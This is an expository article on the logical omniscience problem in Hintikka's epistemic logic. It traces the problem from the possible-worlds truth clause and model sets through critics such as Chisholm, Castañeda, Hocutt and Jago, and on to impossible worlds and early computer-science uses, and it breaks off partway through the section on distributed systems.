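# The logical omniscience problem in Hintikka's epistemic logic: its origin and statement

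## Knowledge as truth in every possibility left open

The standard analysis of knowledge in epistemic logic, the branch of philosophical logic that studies knowledge and belief, implies that a person knows every truth of logic and everything that follows logically from what they know. No real person knows all this, and the mismatch is called the logical omniscience problem. For example, someone starting a sudoku knows the rules and can see the printed digits, which in a properly made puzzle together determine the digit in every empty square. She does not yet know which digit goes in the empty top left corner, but the standard analysis implies that she has known it since she took in the rules and the printed digits.

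The analysis of knowledge as truth in every open possibility goes back to the Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka's book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). The guiding idea is that knowledge rules out possibilities. In his lecture slides *Logic 2*, Schwarz gives the example of a murdered duke and four suspects: the gardener, the butler, the cook and the maid. When the detective learns that the gardener has an alibi, three possibilities remain. The more the detective knows, the fewer possibilities stay open, and the detective knows that the cook did it once this is true in every possibility still open.

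### The truth clause

Epistemic logic writes "Agent a knows that p" as K_a p, or simply K p when there is only one agent. The letters p and q stand for sentences. An atomic sentence has no logical parts; "not", "and", "or" and "if ... then" build longer sentences out of atomic ones. Logicians count "if p then q" as false when p is true and q is false, and as true otherwise.

A possible world is a complete way things could be, in which the laws of logic hold, though a world in a worked example need only specify which of the few sentences under discussion are true. Hintikka came to dislike the term "possible world" and preferred "scenarios". Hendricks and Symons (2006), in *Where's the Bridge?*, quote his 2003 remark that the philosophers' usage was a symptom of "intellectual megalomania".

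Some worlds are compatible with everything the agent knows and others are not. A world v is accessible from a world w, for a given agent, when everything the agent knows at w is true at v. (Hintikka's word for an accessible world is "alternative".) Accessibility is a relation between worlds because what a person knows can itself differ from one world to another. The analysis then comes down to a single clause:

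> K_a p is true at a world w if and only if p is true at every world accessible from w for agent a.

A model consists of a set of worlds, an accessibility relation for each agent, and a specification of which atomic sentences are true at which worlds. A formula is valid if it is true at every world of every model, as "p or not p" is. A formula q is a logical consequence of some premises if q is true at every world of every model where all the premises are true.

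The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) introduces the clause with the example of Zoe, who cannot see into a yard. Let p be "there is a hen in the yard" and q "there is a dog in the yard". These two atomic sentences give four worlds. Suppose that both animals are in the yard, so that w1 in the table below is the actual world, and that Zoe starts with no information about either. She hears clucking and learns p. Later a neighbour, who is in a position to know, tells her that the hen is never out without the dog, so she learns "if p then q".

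| World | p | q | if p then q | Open once Zoe knows p | Open once she also knows "if p then q" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | true | true | true | yes | yes |
| w2 | true | false | false | yes | no |
| w3 | false | true | true | no | no |
| w4 | false | false | true | no | no |

The clucking removes w3 and w4. K p is then true at w1, because p is true at both remaining worlds, but K q is false at w1, because q is false at w2. The neighbour's remark removes w2. Only w1 is left, and q is true there, so by the clause Zoe now knows that there is a dog in the yard.

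In the example, Zoe hears a hen and listens to a neighbour. She never puts the two pieces of information together to infer the conclusion. This hardly matters here, since almost anyone would draw it at once. But under the same clause, she would count as knowing the conclusion however long and difficult the reasoning needed to reach it.

### Why the agent knows every consequence and every valid formula

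Suppose an agent at world w knows every premise in some set, and q is a logical consequence of those premises. By the clause, every premise is true at every world accessible from w. Since q is true wherever all the premises are true, q is also true at every world accessible from w. By the clause again, K q is true at w. So the agent knows every logical consequence of what they know.

If a formula q is valid, it is true at every world of every model, including every world accessible from w. K q is therefore true at w. This holds for any world w in any model, so K q is itself valid. The same reasoning applies to K q, so the agent also knows that they know q, and so on without end.

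An earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, also titled *Epistemic Logic*, combines both results in one statement: if an agent knows every formula in a set, and A follows logically from the set, then the agent knows A. Knowledge of valid formulas is the case in which the set is empty, since a valid formula follows without any premises. Logicians have since drawn finer distinctions within the problem, but these two results are its core.

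The elementary way to check whether a formula is valid is to write out its truth table, which has one row for each way of making its atomic sentences true or false. Two atomic sentences need four rows, and three hundred need 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90. A machine that had checked a billion billion rows every second for the whole age of the universe would have got through fewer than 10^36. Some formulas of that length have short proofs, and a person might recognise them as valid at a glance. But under the clause the agent knows every valid formula, including those that nobody could ever check.

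### What is wrong with the result

Logical omniscience is close to being the content of the analysis, rather than the result of some accidental feature of the model. The clause is an "if and only if". One half is that if Zoe knows p, then p is true at every accessible world. This is true by definition, because an accessible world is one at which everything she knows is true. The other half is that if p is true at every accessible world, then Zoe knows p. But for p to be true at every possible world where everything she knows is true is for p to follow from what she knows, so this half amounts to the claim that Zoe knows whatever follows from what she knows. If a model leaves out some of the possible worlds, she also knows any sentence that would have been false only at the missing ones. It is hard to see how one could keep the clause, with worlds and accessibility understood in this way,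 and avoid omniscience.

That matters because the clause is an account of what knowledge is, and it misdescribes what ordinary people know, not only in cases with three hundred atomic sentences. It also cannot explain one of the main ways people come to know things. On this account, to learn something is to rule out worlds, but a proof rules out none, because its conclusion was already true at every world where its premises were true. Someone who finishes the sudoku after forty minutes has ruled out no possible world that the rules and the printed digits had not already ruled out, so the analysis represents her as knowing exactly the same things before and after. Likewise, a mathematician who knows a set of axioms and spends ten years deriving a theorem from them would have learned nothing about what follows from the axioms.

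A logically omniscient agent can be ignorant of nearly every ordinary fact about the world, as long as those facts do not follow from what the agent knows. The clause does not imply that the agent knows everything that is true, although the word "omniscience" can suggest this. After the clucking and before the neighbour's remark, for example, there was a dog in the yard and Zoe did not know it.

The problem is also distinct from the dispute in epistemology about epistemic closure, which concerns people who have actually done the reasoning. The dispute is over whether someone who knows p, competently deduces q from it, and comes to believe q on that basis thereby knows q. Holliday (2014), in *Epistemic Closure and Epistemic Logic I*, explains the doubt with a medical student who diagnoses a common condition after running laboratory tests to exclude the obvious alternatives. An extremely rare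 disease would produce the same test results, and it makes people immune to the common condition. The student knows about the immunity, so she can deduce from her diagnosis that the patient does not have the rare disease, though she has run no test that could detect it. The American philosopher Fred Dretske argued in 1970 that in cases of this kind a person can know the premises without knowing the conclusion, and that this would be so even for "ideally astute logicians" who never miss an inference.

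Holliday separates this question from the problem of agents who never "put two and two together", and either can arise without the other. Someone who rejects Dretske's argument and holds that competent deduction always extends knowledge still has a logical omniscience problem, because people carry out very few of the deductions open to them. Dretske's astute logicians, as Holliday describes them, know every valid principle of logic but may fail to know some consequences of what they know. The sudoku solver's difficulty is that she has not yet made the deduction, and nobody doubts that she will know the top left digit once she has worked it out.

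### Rules for "knows" before 1962

Philosophers stated rules for "knows" long before anyone interpreted the word using possible worlds. Following the historian Ivan Boh, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the English philosopher Ralph Strode with a fully general system of such rules in his *Consequences* of 1387. In *Epistemic Sophisms, Calculatores and John Mair's Circle*, Hanke (2022) reports that treatises on inference such as Strode's contain the closure rule that modern logicians call axiom K, on which an agent who knows p and knows "if p then q" also knows q.

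The medieval wording sets more conditions on knowing a conclusion than the possible-worlds clause does. In a version Hanke quotes from Jerome Pardo, who taught logic in Paris around 1500, someone knows the conclusion of a valid inference if they know that the inference is valid and know its premise. The rule therefore does not imply that people know conclusions whose connection to the premises they have never noticed. Pardo also considered requiring that the person's will not divert their mind from considering the conclusion, though he did not think this quite necessary. The possible-worlds clause has no such condition on attention.

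Medieval logicians also looked for counterexamples. Hanke describes one from Paul of Venice about three bodies. Body a exceeds b in length by too little for anyone to notice, and b exceeds c by a similarly unnoticeable amount, but anyone can see that a is longer than c. To an observer, a and b appear equal, and so do b and c. The observer knows that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, so a and c should also appear equal, but they don't. Paul answered that each premise appears true on its own, but the two do not appear true together. Parisian logicians of the early sixteenth century restated the puzzle in terms of assent and knowledge. It seems weak as an objection to a rule about knowledge, because a is in fact longer than b and nobody can know a falsehood, but it has real force against a rule about assent.

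Modern work began in the late 1940s and the 1950s, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright the main credit for starting it, in 1951. Von Wright treated "known" as a modal notion, like "necessary". His 1951 paper *Deontic Logic* (reissued in a 1957 collection) lists three groups of notions side by side: the necessary, the possible and the contingent; the verified (known to be true), the undecided and the falsified; and the obligatory, the permitted and the forbidden. The paper is about obligation, and in it von Wright had to decide whether an act that one performs whatever one does, such as either paying a debt or not paying it, is obligatory as a matter of logic. His method broke each formula down into a list of cases. A contradiction has no cases, and if an empty list counts as false, such an act is always obligatory.

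Von Wright hesitated to accept this, and compared the other families. He thought it was obviously a truth of logic that a tautology is necessary, but not that a tautology is known, since "a proposition may be tautologous (contradictory) without our knowing it". He concluded that obligation resembles knowledge on this point and left the law out of his system. Eleven years before Hintikka's book, von Wright had therefore already considered the principle that valid formulas are known, in the simple case of tautologies, and rejected it.

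He was free to do so because he was choosing laws one at a time, by whether each sounded right. Hendricks and Symons think that this early work was of limited philosophical use because it lacked a suitable semantics, an account of when sentences containing K are true. Possible worlds supplied one. Logicians could then use the clause to calculate which principles hold, and could trace disagreements about particular principles to disagreements about accessibility. The principle that whatever an agent knows is true holds exactly when every world is accessible from itself. The principle that an agent who knows p also knows that they know p holds exactly when any world reachable in two steps of accessibility is reachable in one. A philosopher who doubts the second principle can drop its condition and keep the rest. But axiom K and the rule that the agent knows each valid formula hold in every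 model of this kind, so they can't be avoided by dropping a condition on accessibility. Hintikka's own rules of 1962 were about sets of sentences describing worlds, and they led him to the same result.

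## Hintikka's 1962 rules and his own answer

In *Knowledge and Belief*, Hintikka worked with sets of sentences rather than directly with worlds, and gave rules for which sets could describe a way things might be. Väänänen (2005), in *Hintikka, Jaakko (1929–)*, contrasts this with the approach of the American logician Saul Kripke, whose worlds are full models that fix whether every sentence is true or false. Hintikka's sets can leave most sentences undecided, but they still don't allow for an agent who hasn't thought everything through.

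### Model sets

Hintikka called a set of sentences a model set if it obeys certain rules. Arló-Costa, in *Mainstream and Formal Epistemology*, lists the six that govern "not", "and" and "or":

- If a sentence is in the set, its negation is not.
- If "p and q" is in the set, so are p and q.
- If "p or q" is in the set, so is at least one of p and q.
- If "not not-p" is in the set, so is p.
- If "not (p and q)" is in the set, so is at least one of not-p and not-q.
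- If "not (p or q)" is in the set, so are both not-p and not-q.

"If p then q" can count as short for "not-p or q", and further rules cover "some" and "every".

Apart from the ban on contradictions, each rule requires a set that contains a longer sentence to contain certain shorter ones too. None of the rules requires a set to contain either p or not-p. Arló-Costa points out that in a language with three atomic sentences, a set containing just one of them is a model set. In Zoe's case, where p is "there is a hen in the yard" and q is "there is a dog in the yard", the set containing only p is compatible with both the world with a dog and the world without one.

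A partial description is enough for Hintikka's purposes because, as Väänänen reports, a sentence has a model if and only if it belongs to some model set. One can therefore test whether sentences could all be true together by trying to build a model set that contains them. For example, no model set contains p, "not-p or q", and not-q. The rule for "or" requires the set to contain either not-p or q, but not-p clashes with p, and q clashes with not-q. The failed attempt is also a proof that q follows from p and "if p then q". Logicians call the branching diagram of such an attempt a semantic tableau.

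### The rules for "knows"

Hintikka added a second symbol, P_a p, for "it is possible, for all that a knows, that p". He also grouped model sets into model systems. A model system is a collection of model sets with a relation of alternativeness for each agent, the counterpart of accessibility between worlds. Informally, a set N is an alternative to a set M, for agent a, when nothing in the situation that N describes conflicts with what a knows in the situation that M describes. With plain names in place of Hintikka's codes, the rules that matter here are these:

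| Rule | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | If K_a p is in M, then p is in M. | Whatever a knows is true. |
| Ignorance | If "not K_a p" is in M, then P_a not-p is in M. | If a does not know that p, then it is possible, for all a knows, that not p. |
| Open possibility | If P_a p is in M, then p is in at least one alternative to M for a. | Whatever is possible for all a knows holds in some alternative. |
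| Transfer | If K_a p is in M, then p is in every alternative to M for a. | Whatever a knows holds in every alternative. |
| Retention | If K_a p is in M, then K_a p is in every alternative to M for a. | Whatever a knows, a still knows in every alternative. |

Transfer follows from Retention and Truth. If K_a p is in M, then by Retention K_a p is also in each alternative to M, and by Truth so is p.

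Retention also implies that someone who knows something knows that they know it. Suppose M contained both K_a p and "not K_a K_a p". Some alternative would then contain "not K_a p", by Ignorance and Open possibility. The same alternative would also contain K_a p, by Retention, which is a contradiction.

Alternativeness need not be symmetric. Hintikka's reason, which Arló-Costa quotes, is that what a person knows is compatible with their knowing more, and the extra knowledge might conflict with something that is still possible for all they know now. Suppose Zoe has heard the hen and there is in fact no dog. On Hintikka's view, for all she knows, there is a dog and she knows it. A situation in which she knows there is a dog is therefore an alternative to her actual one. But the actual situation is not an alternative to that one, because it contains no dog.

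### Deriving the result

Suppose that q is a logical consequence of p, so that no model set contains both p and not-q. Now try to describe a case in which a knows p and does not know q.

1. K_a p is in M (supposition).
2. "Not K_a q" is in M (supposition).
3. P_a not-q is in M (from line 2, by Ignorance).
4. Not-q is in some alternative N to M (from line 3, by Open possibility).
5. p is in N (from line 1, by Transfer).
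6. N contains both p and not-q, which no model set does (lines 4 and 5).

So no model set, in any model system, contains both K_a p and "not K_a q". If a knows several premises, Transfer puts each of them into N in the same way. In Zoe's case, N would have to contain p, "not-p or q" and not-q, which no model set can contain together.

The proof that a knows every valid formula is even simpler. Suppose q is valid and M contains "not K_a q". By lines 3 and 4, some alternative to M again contains not-q. But no model set contains the negation of a valid formula, so no model set contains "not K_a q" either.

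This argument differs slightly from the one about worlds because model sets are partial. A model set that contains K_a p need not contain K_a q, and it may contain no sentence about whether a knows q, but it can't contain "not K_a q". Titiev (1980), in *On Self-Sustenance in Systems of Epistemic Logic*, describes this as Hintikka's general method, which establishes a formula by showing that no model set in any permitted model system contains its negation. A partial description can leave open whether the sudoku solver knows the top left digit, but no description can include the fact that she doesn't. In these models, knowledge depends on what holds across all the alternatives. Arló-Costa concludes that this relational form, not the completeness of the points it relates, is a main cause of logical omniscience.

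As with worlds, giving up the principle that people know that they know would not solve the problem. The derivation uses Ignorance, Open possibility and Transfer. In Hintikka's system Transfer comes from Retention, so someone who drops Retention has to add Transfer as a separate rule to connect what a knows with the alternatives. The six lines of the derivation still work unchanged. Väänänen's general definition of a model system has such a rule and no counterpart of Retention. The derivation does not need Truth as a separate step either, so Hintikka's rules for belief, which allow people to believe falsehoods, have the parallel result that people believe whatever follows from what they believe.

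### "Defensible" in place of "consistent"

Hintikka discussed this consequence in the book itself and accepted that it was provable from his rules. He also held that one may not infer "he knows that q" from "he knows that p" merely because q follows from p, since the person may fail to see that it does. Someone can know the axioms of a theory without knowing its theorems. Hintikka thus appears to have proved that no one can know p without knowing everything that follows from it, while insisting that people sometimes do.

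Hintikka kept the rules but changed his account of what they define. Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, reconstructs his reasoning from Hintikka's own text. Someone may say "I know that p" and also "it is possible, for all I know, that not q", where q follows from p by a long chain of reasoning. These two statements are consistent in the ordinary sense, and both may well be true, yet no model set contains them both. Hintikka inferred that the property his rules define "is unlike inconsistency", and he gave new names to it and related properties.

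| Usual term | Hintikka's term | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| consistent | defensible | Some model set in some model system contains all the sentences. |
| inconsistent | indefensible | No model set in any model system contains them all. |
| valid | self-sustaining | The negation of the sentence is indefensible. |
| p implies q | p virtually implies q | p together with not-q is indefensible. |

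The new terms coincide with the old ones for sentences that do not mention knowledge or belief, but differ for sentences such as K_a p and K_a q. When q follows from p, the derivation shows that K_a p virtually implies K_a q, but on Hintikka's account it does not show that everyone who knows p knows q.

Hintikka's new term needs an explanation of what is wrong with an indefensible combination of statements, and the one he gives appeals to argument. Suppose that someone says they know p but denies knowing whether q is true, and that another person can show them that q follows from p "by means of some argument which he would be willing to accept". The first person would then be irrational to keep denying that they know q. In typical cases, saying that K_a p virtually implies K_a q means that a's denial is open to this kind of criticism.

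The sudoku solver, for example, says that she knows the rules and the printed digits but not what goes in the top left corner. A friend takes her through the eliminations one at a time, using only the rules and digits she has said she knows. She can then no longer reasonably say that she does not know the digit, and she could have reached it alone by following the consequences of what she knew far enough. By contrast, after the clucking and before the neighbour's remark, Zoe says that she does not know whether there is a dog in the yard, and no argument from the presence of the hen could make her withdraw this. She would need new information, so her statement is defensible.

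If two of a witness's statements are inconsistent in the ordinary sense, at least one of them was false all along, and the cross-examiner only brings this out. But the sudoku solver's statement that she did not know the digit was true when she made it. Her friend's argument gives her that knowledge, so she can no longer truly repeat the statement. This is why Hintikka could call the combination indefensible and still allow that it is often true.

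It also fits the way he introduced the terms. In the book, defensibility applies primarily to statements, which are acts of uttering or writing a sentence on some occasion. A sentence is defensible only derivatively, if the statements people make with it are defensible as far as one can tell from the form of words alone. People can criticise a statement, and ask whoever made it to take it back, even if what was said was true.

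### The most knowledgeable of possible worlds

A few pages later Hintikka explained the same terms differently. He wrote that his results apply directly only to the "most knowledgeable of possible worlds", in which everybody follows the consequences of what they know as far as those consequences lead. He denied that the results bear directly on "what is true or false in the actual world". A sentence is self-sustaining if it is true in all of these most knowledgeable worlds and defensible if it is true in at least one.

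Titiev compares this passage with a 1966 paper in which Hintikka used the phrase "epistemically perfect world" for the same idea. The inhabitants of such a world see every consequence of what they actively know, so solving a sudoku would be pointless for them. Like any logically omniscient agent, they can still be ignorant of ordinary facts.

The restriction severely limits how the results can be applied. If an actual person knows p, and q follows from p, the logic alone doesn't determine whether that person knows q. That would require the further premise that the person has followed the consequences of p as far as q, which the system cannot express. The logic does support the conditional conclusion that anyone who knows p and has followed its consequences all the way knows q.

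Titiev also found a technical difficulty in equating self-sustaining sentences with those true in every epistemically perfect world. If the equation holds, anything that follows from self-sustaining sentences by ordinary propositional logic should also be self-sustaining, since it will be true in every such world too. This fails in the book's full system, which has rules for names and for "some" and "every", taken with Hintikka's 1966 amendment to one rule about identity. In that system it is self-sustaining that if a knows who c is, then a knows that a knows who c is. It is also self-sustaining that if a and b are the same person, and a knows that a knows who c is, then b knows that a knows who c is. Together they imply that if a and b are the same person and a knows who c is, then b knows that a knows who c is, but this sentence is not self-sustaining. The problem arises from having two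 names for one knower and does not affect the rules for "not", "and", "or" and "knows" that produce logical omniscience.

### A norm for claims or a description of ideal knowers

Hintikka's two explanations suggest different views of what his logic is about. On one view, it states a norm for actual people. It identifies the combinations of claims that a person could not maintain when faced with argument, without implying anything about how much the person knows before the argument. On the other view, the logic describes ideal knowers and is true of them without qualification. It applies to actual people only to the extent that they resemble the ideal.

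Jago reads the defence in terms of argument as an attempt to give normative reasons for accepting the closure principles. But he thinks the rules define a standard notion of consistency and an idealised notion of knowledge, so "consistent" was not the word that needed replacing. Hintikka argued differently in 1966. If self-sustaining sentences are those true in every epistemically perfect world, he said, then "know" can be said to have essentially its ordinary sense. The word means the same for the inhabitants of those worlds as for everyone else, and they simply know more. This seems a fair reply to Jago about the meaning of the word, but it leaves the logic without a general account of what ordinary people know, which the truth clause appeared to offer.

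The two views also treat statements about other people differently. Suppose a teacher says of a student, "She knows the axioms, but she does not know this theorem." If the logic describes ideal knowers, the sentence is not puzzling, because it is false in every epistemically perfect world but may be true in the actual one. If the logic states a norm for claims, the sentence is indefensible, yet the teacher has made no mistake and nobody could argue the teacher out of it. An argument could persuade only the student. Hintikka's first critics soon raised this difficulty.

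The two explanations can be reconciled if every consequence of what a person knows can be reached by an argument that the person would accept. An epistemically perfect world is then one where everyone has already followed all such arguments, and an indefensible denial is one that nobody there would make. But under either explanation, the logic cannot represent the forty minutes that the sudoku solver spends finding such an argument.

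## The first critics and Hintikka's change of mind, 1963-1979

In 1963, a year after the book came out, the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm objected that reports like the teacher's can be true even though Hintikka's rules make them indefensible. As Jago recounts it, Chisholm thought that if anything is indefensible, it is the other person's "neglect to draw all of the consequences" of what they know, not the report of that neglect. Chisholm added that "shocking" or "epistemically scandalous" would be less misleading than "indefensible". Another critic, Max Hocutt, answered that these words have the same fault, because the scandal would still lie in the student's reasoning, not in the teacher's remark.

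Limiting Hintikka's explanation to people talking about themselves would not fit his logic, even though in his own example the speaker is also the person who has missed the consequence. The formula K_a p contains a name, not "I", and the derivation of logical omniscience is the same whoever a is and whoever is speaking. Even in the first person, "neglect" seems too harsh. Hendricks and Symons use another phrase of Chisholm's to explain defensibility as not falling victim to "epistemic negligence", but someone who started a sudoku a minute ago has not been negligent.

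### "Much too strong"

Héctor-Neri Castañeda mostly praised Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* when he reviewed it in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 1964. The blurb for the book's reissue quotes his verdict that it was "probably the single most important contribution to philosophical technology" since C. I. Lewis invented the system of strict implication, from which modern modal logic grew. But he also made a serious complaint, that Hintikka's senses of "know" and "believe" were "much too strong" for real people. Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque (2015) cite this complaint in *Towards Tractable Inference for Resource-Bounded Agents* as an early statement of the logical omniscience problem.

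This objection is more fundamental than Chisholm's, which was about a label. Hintikka had replaced "consistent" with "defensible" but left the symbol K unchanged, so an objection to what K means was still unanswered.

The book contained one way to weaken K. According to Klassen and colleagues, Hintikka mentioned that one could read K_a p as "it follows from what a knows that p", though he did not favour this reading. It makes logical omniscience harmless, because the top left digit does follow from what the sudoku solver knows, whether or not she ever works it out. But the logic then has no symbol for what she actually knows, which was supposed to be its subject.

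### The ideal knower

Another response is to keep the strong sense of "know" and say that it applies to an ideal person. The English logician E. J. Lemmon proposed this in 1959, before Hintikka's book, describing the knower in the formulas of epistemic logic as "a kind of logical fiction, the rational man". If the rational man knows p and knows "if p then q", he also knows q. Lemmon admitted that ordinary people are not like this. He suggested that the logic might instead have a normative role, helping to settle what ought to count as knowledge.

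In his 1972 article "Is Epistemic Logic Possible?", Hocutt attacked the idea of an ideal knower. He began with a "logically obtuse" man who knows p and knows "if p then q" but fails to conclude q. This man is a counterexample to axiom K, which applies only to people who know the conditional as well as p. After the clucking, "if p then q" was true, but Zoe did not know it, so the axiom did not imply that she knew there was a dog. Hocutt argued that epistemic logicians have no good way to deal with the obtuse man. If they say that their theorems concern only ideal knowers, the system is not epistemic, because its subject is no longer knowledge as people have it. If they say that the theorems concern ordinary knowledge, the obtuse man makes one of them false, and a system whose theorems can be false is not a logic. Hocutt also thought that the ideal knower explained nothing, because the only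 definition on offer was that an ideal knower is whoever satisfies the theorems, which makes it trivial to say that the theorems are true of ideal knowers.

That last charge seems too strong against Hintikka. He had described the inhabitants of his most knowledgeable worlds as people who follow the consequences of what they know as far as they lead. A reader can understand this description without having seen any theorems. It explains why such people satisfy axiom K, but not why they would also know that they know, which is a different ability. The dilemma remains, though, because Hintikka accepted that his results do not apply directly to the actual world, which is more or less what Hocutt meant by saying that the logic is not epistemic.

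Some logicians were content to separate epistemic logic from the analysis of knowledge. Wolfgang Lenzen, quoted by Hendricks and Symons, wrote in 1978 that the search for the correct analysis of knowledge hardly affects which principles of epistemic logic are valid. Hendricks and Symons think this separation would make the logic fairly uninteresting to philosophers. They prefer something like Lemmon's approach, on which the logic describes agents who meet certain minimum standards of rationality. But it is hard to see how these standards could be minimal if nobody has ever met them.

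McLane defended idealised logics against Hocutt in 1979, and looked more favourably on reading them as norms. On such a reading, the ideal knower is someone whose reasoning people should try to match, and the obtuse man is no more a counterexample than a thief is to a law against theft. Hocutt had already objected that this gets the explanation backwards, since the illogicality of contradictions explains why people should not think them.

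Another, simpler difficulty is that a duty to know every consequence of what one knows would include checking formulas with three hundred atomic sentences, which nobody can do, and deriving endless trivial consequences, which nobody has any reason to do. Hintikka had rejected such a duty in 1962, writing that logic determines only which conclusions people may draw, "if we wish and we are clever enough". His own, much weaker norm was that people should stop denying that they know something once someone has shown them that it follows from what they know.

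### Arguments that the agent would accept

This weaker norm depends on the idea of an argument that the agent would accept. Hocutt thought that making this idea precise leaves "merely logic applied to the propositional contents" of knowledge claims. Jago works through the steps that lead to this result.

Hintikka's explanation can be treated as a test, under which it is indefensible for someone to know certain premises and not know q exactly when some argument the person would accept establishes q from those premises. The test can justify the logic only if it gives the same results as the rules. Jago shows that the existence of such an argument is neither sufficient nor necessary for indefensibility under the rules.

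It is not sufficient because people readily accept things that are not truths of logic. Almost anyone will agree, with little or no argument, that nothing can be red all over and green all over at the same time. But this depends on the meanings of "red" and "green". Hintikka's rules do not cover colours, so they allow for a person who does not know that nothing can be both.

It is not necessary because some people would reject arguments that the rules treat as good. An intuitionist logician, for instance, does not accept certain classical forms of proof and will not be persuaded by an argument that uses them. Some sentences are too long for anyone to take in, let alone accept. Jago also borrows Timothy Williamson's example of a conspiracy theorist who believes that there are no foxes, and that "all foxes are foxes" could be true only if there were some. No proof will persuade her that all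 foxes are foxes, but under Hintikka's rules it is still indefensible to say that she does not know it.

One can repair the test by dropping the condition that the person would accept the argument, holding everyone to the same standard, and allowing only purely logical arguments. The test then agrees with Hintikka's rules, under which knowledge of the premises leads to knowledge of q exactly when there is a proof of q from the premises. But this is the result that needed justifying, so the justification is circular. Jago credits Chisholm with noticing the circularity first.

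Hintikka had said only that his explanation fits typical cases, so he could perhaps have ignored the conspiracy theorist. But his rules apply to untypical cases too, and the explanation that works for a sudoku and a patient friend does not work for a proof too long for anyone to read in a lifetime.

### Worlds that only look possible

In *Questions of Epistemic Logic in Hintikka*, Knuuttila describes Hintikka as modifying his views in response to criticism. Hintikka made a large change to his view of logical omniscience in his 1970 paper "Knowledge, Belief, and Logical Consequence". There he restricted the principle that someone who knows p also knows everything that follows from p, so that they need to know only its obvious or "surface" consequences.

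On Hintikka's approach, how obvious a consequence is depends roughly on how many individuals one has to consider together to reach it. In school geometry, for example, the hard step in a proof is often drawing an extra line that is in neither the given figure nor the theorem. A student who considers only the lines already on the page may never find the proof.

Hintikka (1975), in *Impossible Possible Worlds Vindicated*, then gave an account of this in terms of worlds. Jago sets out the problem, as Hintikka now saw it, as four claims that cannot all be true:

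1. A person knows that p if and only if p is true at every world that is epistemically possible for them.
2. There are cases in which someone knows p, and q follows logically from p, but the person does not know q.
3. A sentence is a truth of logic if and only if it is true at every logically possible world.
4. Every epistemically possible world is logically possible.

Let p be a statement of the rules of sudoku and the printed digits, and let q be a statement of the correct digit for the top left corner. The solver knows p, so by claim 1 p is true at every world that is epistemically possible for her. She does not know q, so q is false at one of these worlds. By claim 4 that world is logically possible. "If p then q" is a truth of logic, so by claim 3 it is true at every logically possible world, including this one. This is a contradiction, because p is true and q is false there.

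Hintikka did not consider giving up claim 2. Jago defends that claim by pointing out that mathematicians plainly learned something from the first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He is answering the objection that a valid argument's conclusion is already contained in its premises, so deduction never tells anyone anything new. Claim 1 is Hintikka's own analysis of knowledge, and claim 3 is the usual account of logical truth. That leaves claim 4, which Hintikka rejected. He thought people had been assuming it "tacitly, maybe even unwittingly". He rejected it because people follow the consequences of what they know only so far, and therefore have to keep an eye on "options which only look possible" but contain hidden contradictions.

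In 1962 Hintikka had kept the rules but limited what they applied to. In 1975 he let the truth clause apply to ordinary people again, but changed which worlds it covers. An epistemically possible world is now one that a person cannot rule out with the reasoning they are capable of. Some of these are impossible worlds, which break the laws of logic in ways the person cannot see. Reasoning can therefore rule out further worlds. While the sudoku solver is still working, worlds with the wrong digit in the corner remain possible for her, and she rules them out by finishing the puzzle.

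### Urn models

The proposal needs an account of impossible worlds, and Hintikka took one from the Finnish logician Veikko Rantala. One checks a sentence against a world by drawing objects from an urn, with one draw for each level of nested "some" or "every". In an ordinary world the urn's contents stay the same, but in Rantala's models objects can disappear between draws. Suppose an urn holds one red ball and one green ball, and the red one disappears after the first draw. "There is a red ball" is true, since one can draw it first. "Every ball weighs the same as itself" is also true. "No ball weighs the same as any red ball" takes two draws, one for each ball in the comparison, and is true because the second draw can never produce a red ball. The three sentences contradict each other, since the first two imply that some ball weighs the same as a red ball. But someone who considers only one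 draw at a time will not notice the contradiction. If the urn changes only at the tenth draw, the model agrees with an ordinary world on every sentence that needs nine draws or fewer.

Hintikka called such worlds "so subtly inconsistent" that an everyday logician could not perceive the inconsistency. Each person has a level of competence, which is the number of draws they can think through. Their epistemically possible worlds are among those where the urn stays the same for at least that many draws. A person who can manage three draws may therefore fail to know a truth of logic that needs four.

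This improves on the 1962 account, but the urn changes only how "some" and "every" work. The rules for "not", "and" and "or" are the usual ones in every urn model. Jago points out that people therefore still know every truth of propositional logic and everything that follows by propositional logic from what they know. This includes the formulas with three hundred atomic sentences and the sudoku. With 729 atomic sentences, one for each digit in each square, one can write the sudoku's rules using only "not", "and" and "or", and the digit in the corner then follows by propositional logic alone. So if the solver knows the rules in this form, she already knows the answer, and urn models cannot supply the worlds that she is supposed to be ruling out.

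Jago also doubts that a number of draws can measure anyone's competence. If a mathematician proves a theorem that takes ten draws to understand, her level must be at least ten. The account then implies that she also knows every nine-draw sentence that follows from what she knows, at least as far as ten-draw models can show. Some of these sentences may be unrelated to her theorem, and she may never have thought about them. Giving her a lower level would avoid this, but then it is unclear what the level measures, since she has proved a theorem beyond it.

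### Where the name came from

In their textbook *Reasoning About Knowledge* (1995), Ronald Fagin, Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi credit Hintikka's 1962 book with the name "logical omniscience". Jago says Hintikka's book discusses the problem but doesn't use that name. He is probably right, because he goes through the relevant passages closely and the terms he finds there are "indefensible" and "self-sustaining".

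The phrase "logical omniscience" was certainly in print by 1975. Hintikka opens his paper on impossible possible worlds, later reprinted in a volume of selected essays (Hintikka 1989), by defining logical omniscience as the assumption that everyone knows all the logical consequences of what they know. He calls this assumption "obviously mistaken" and remarks that people had often criticised his analysis for being committed to it. The name may also have been familiar by then. The problem dates from 1962 at the latest, but it remains unclear who first called it logical omniscience.

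## Reasoning About Knowledge and the separate forms of the problem

By the 1980s much of the work on logical omniscience had moved to computer science. In a review of Halpern's 1986 survey article *Reasoning About Knowledge*, William Rapaport remarked that computer scientists had paid the problem more serious attention than "pure philosophers of mind or of language". Yet omniscience did no harm in one of computer scientists' main uses for epistemic logic.

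### Knowledge that nobody has to compute

A distributed system is a group of processors that exchange messages. Rapaport explains how the truth clause applies to such a system. A possible world is a global state, which is a description of the state of every processor at once. For a given processor, two global states are accessible from each other when that processor's state is the same in both. A processor then "knows" that p if p is true in every global state compatible with its own state.

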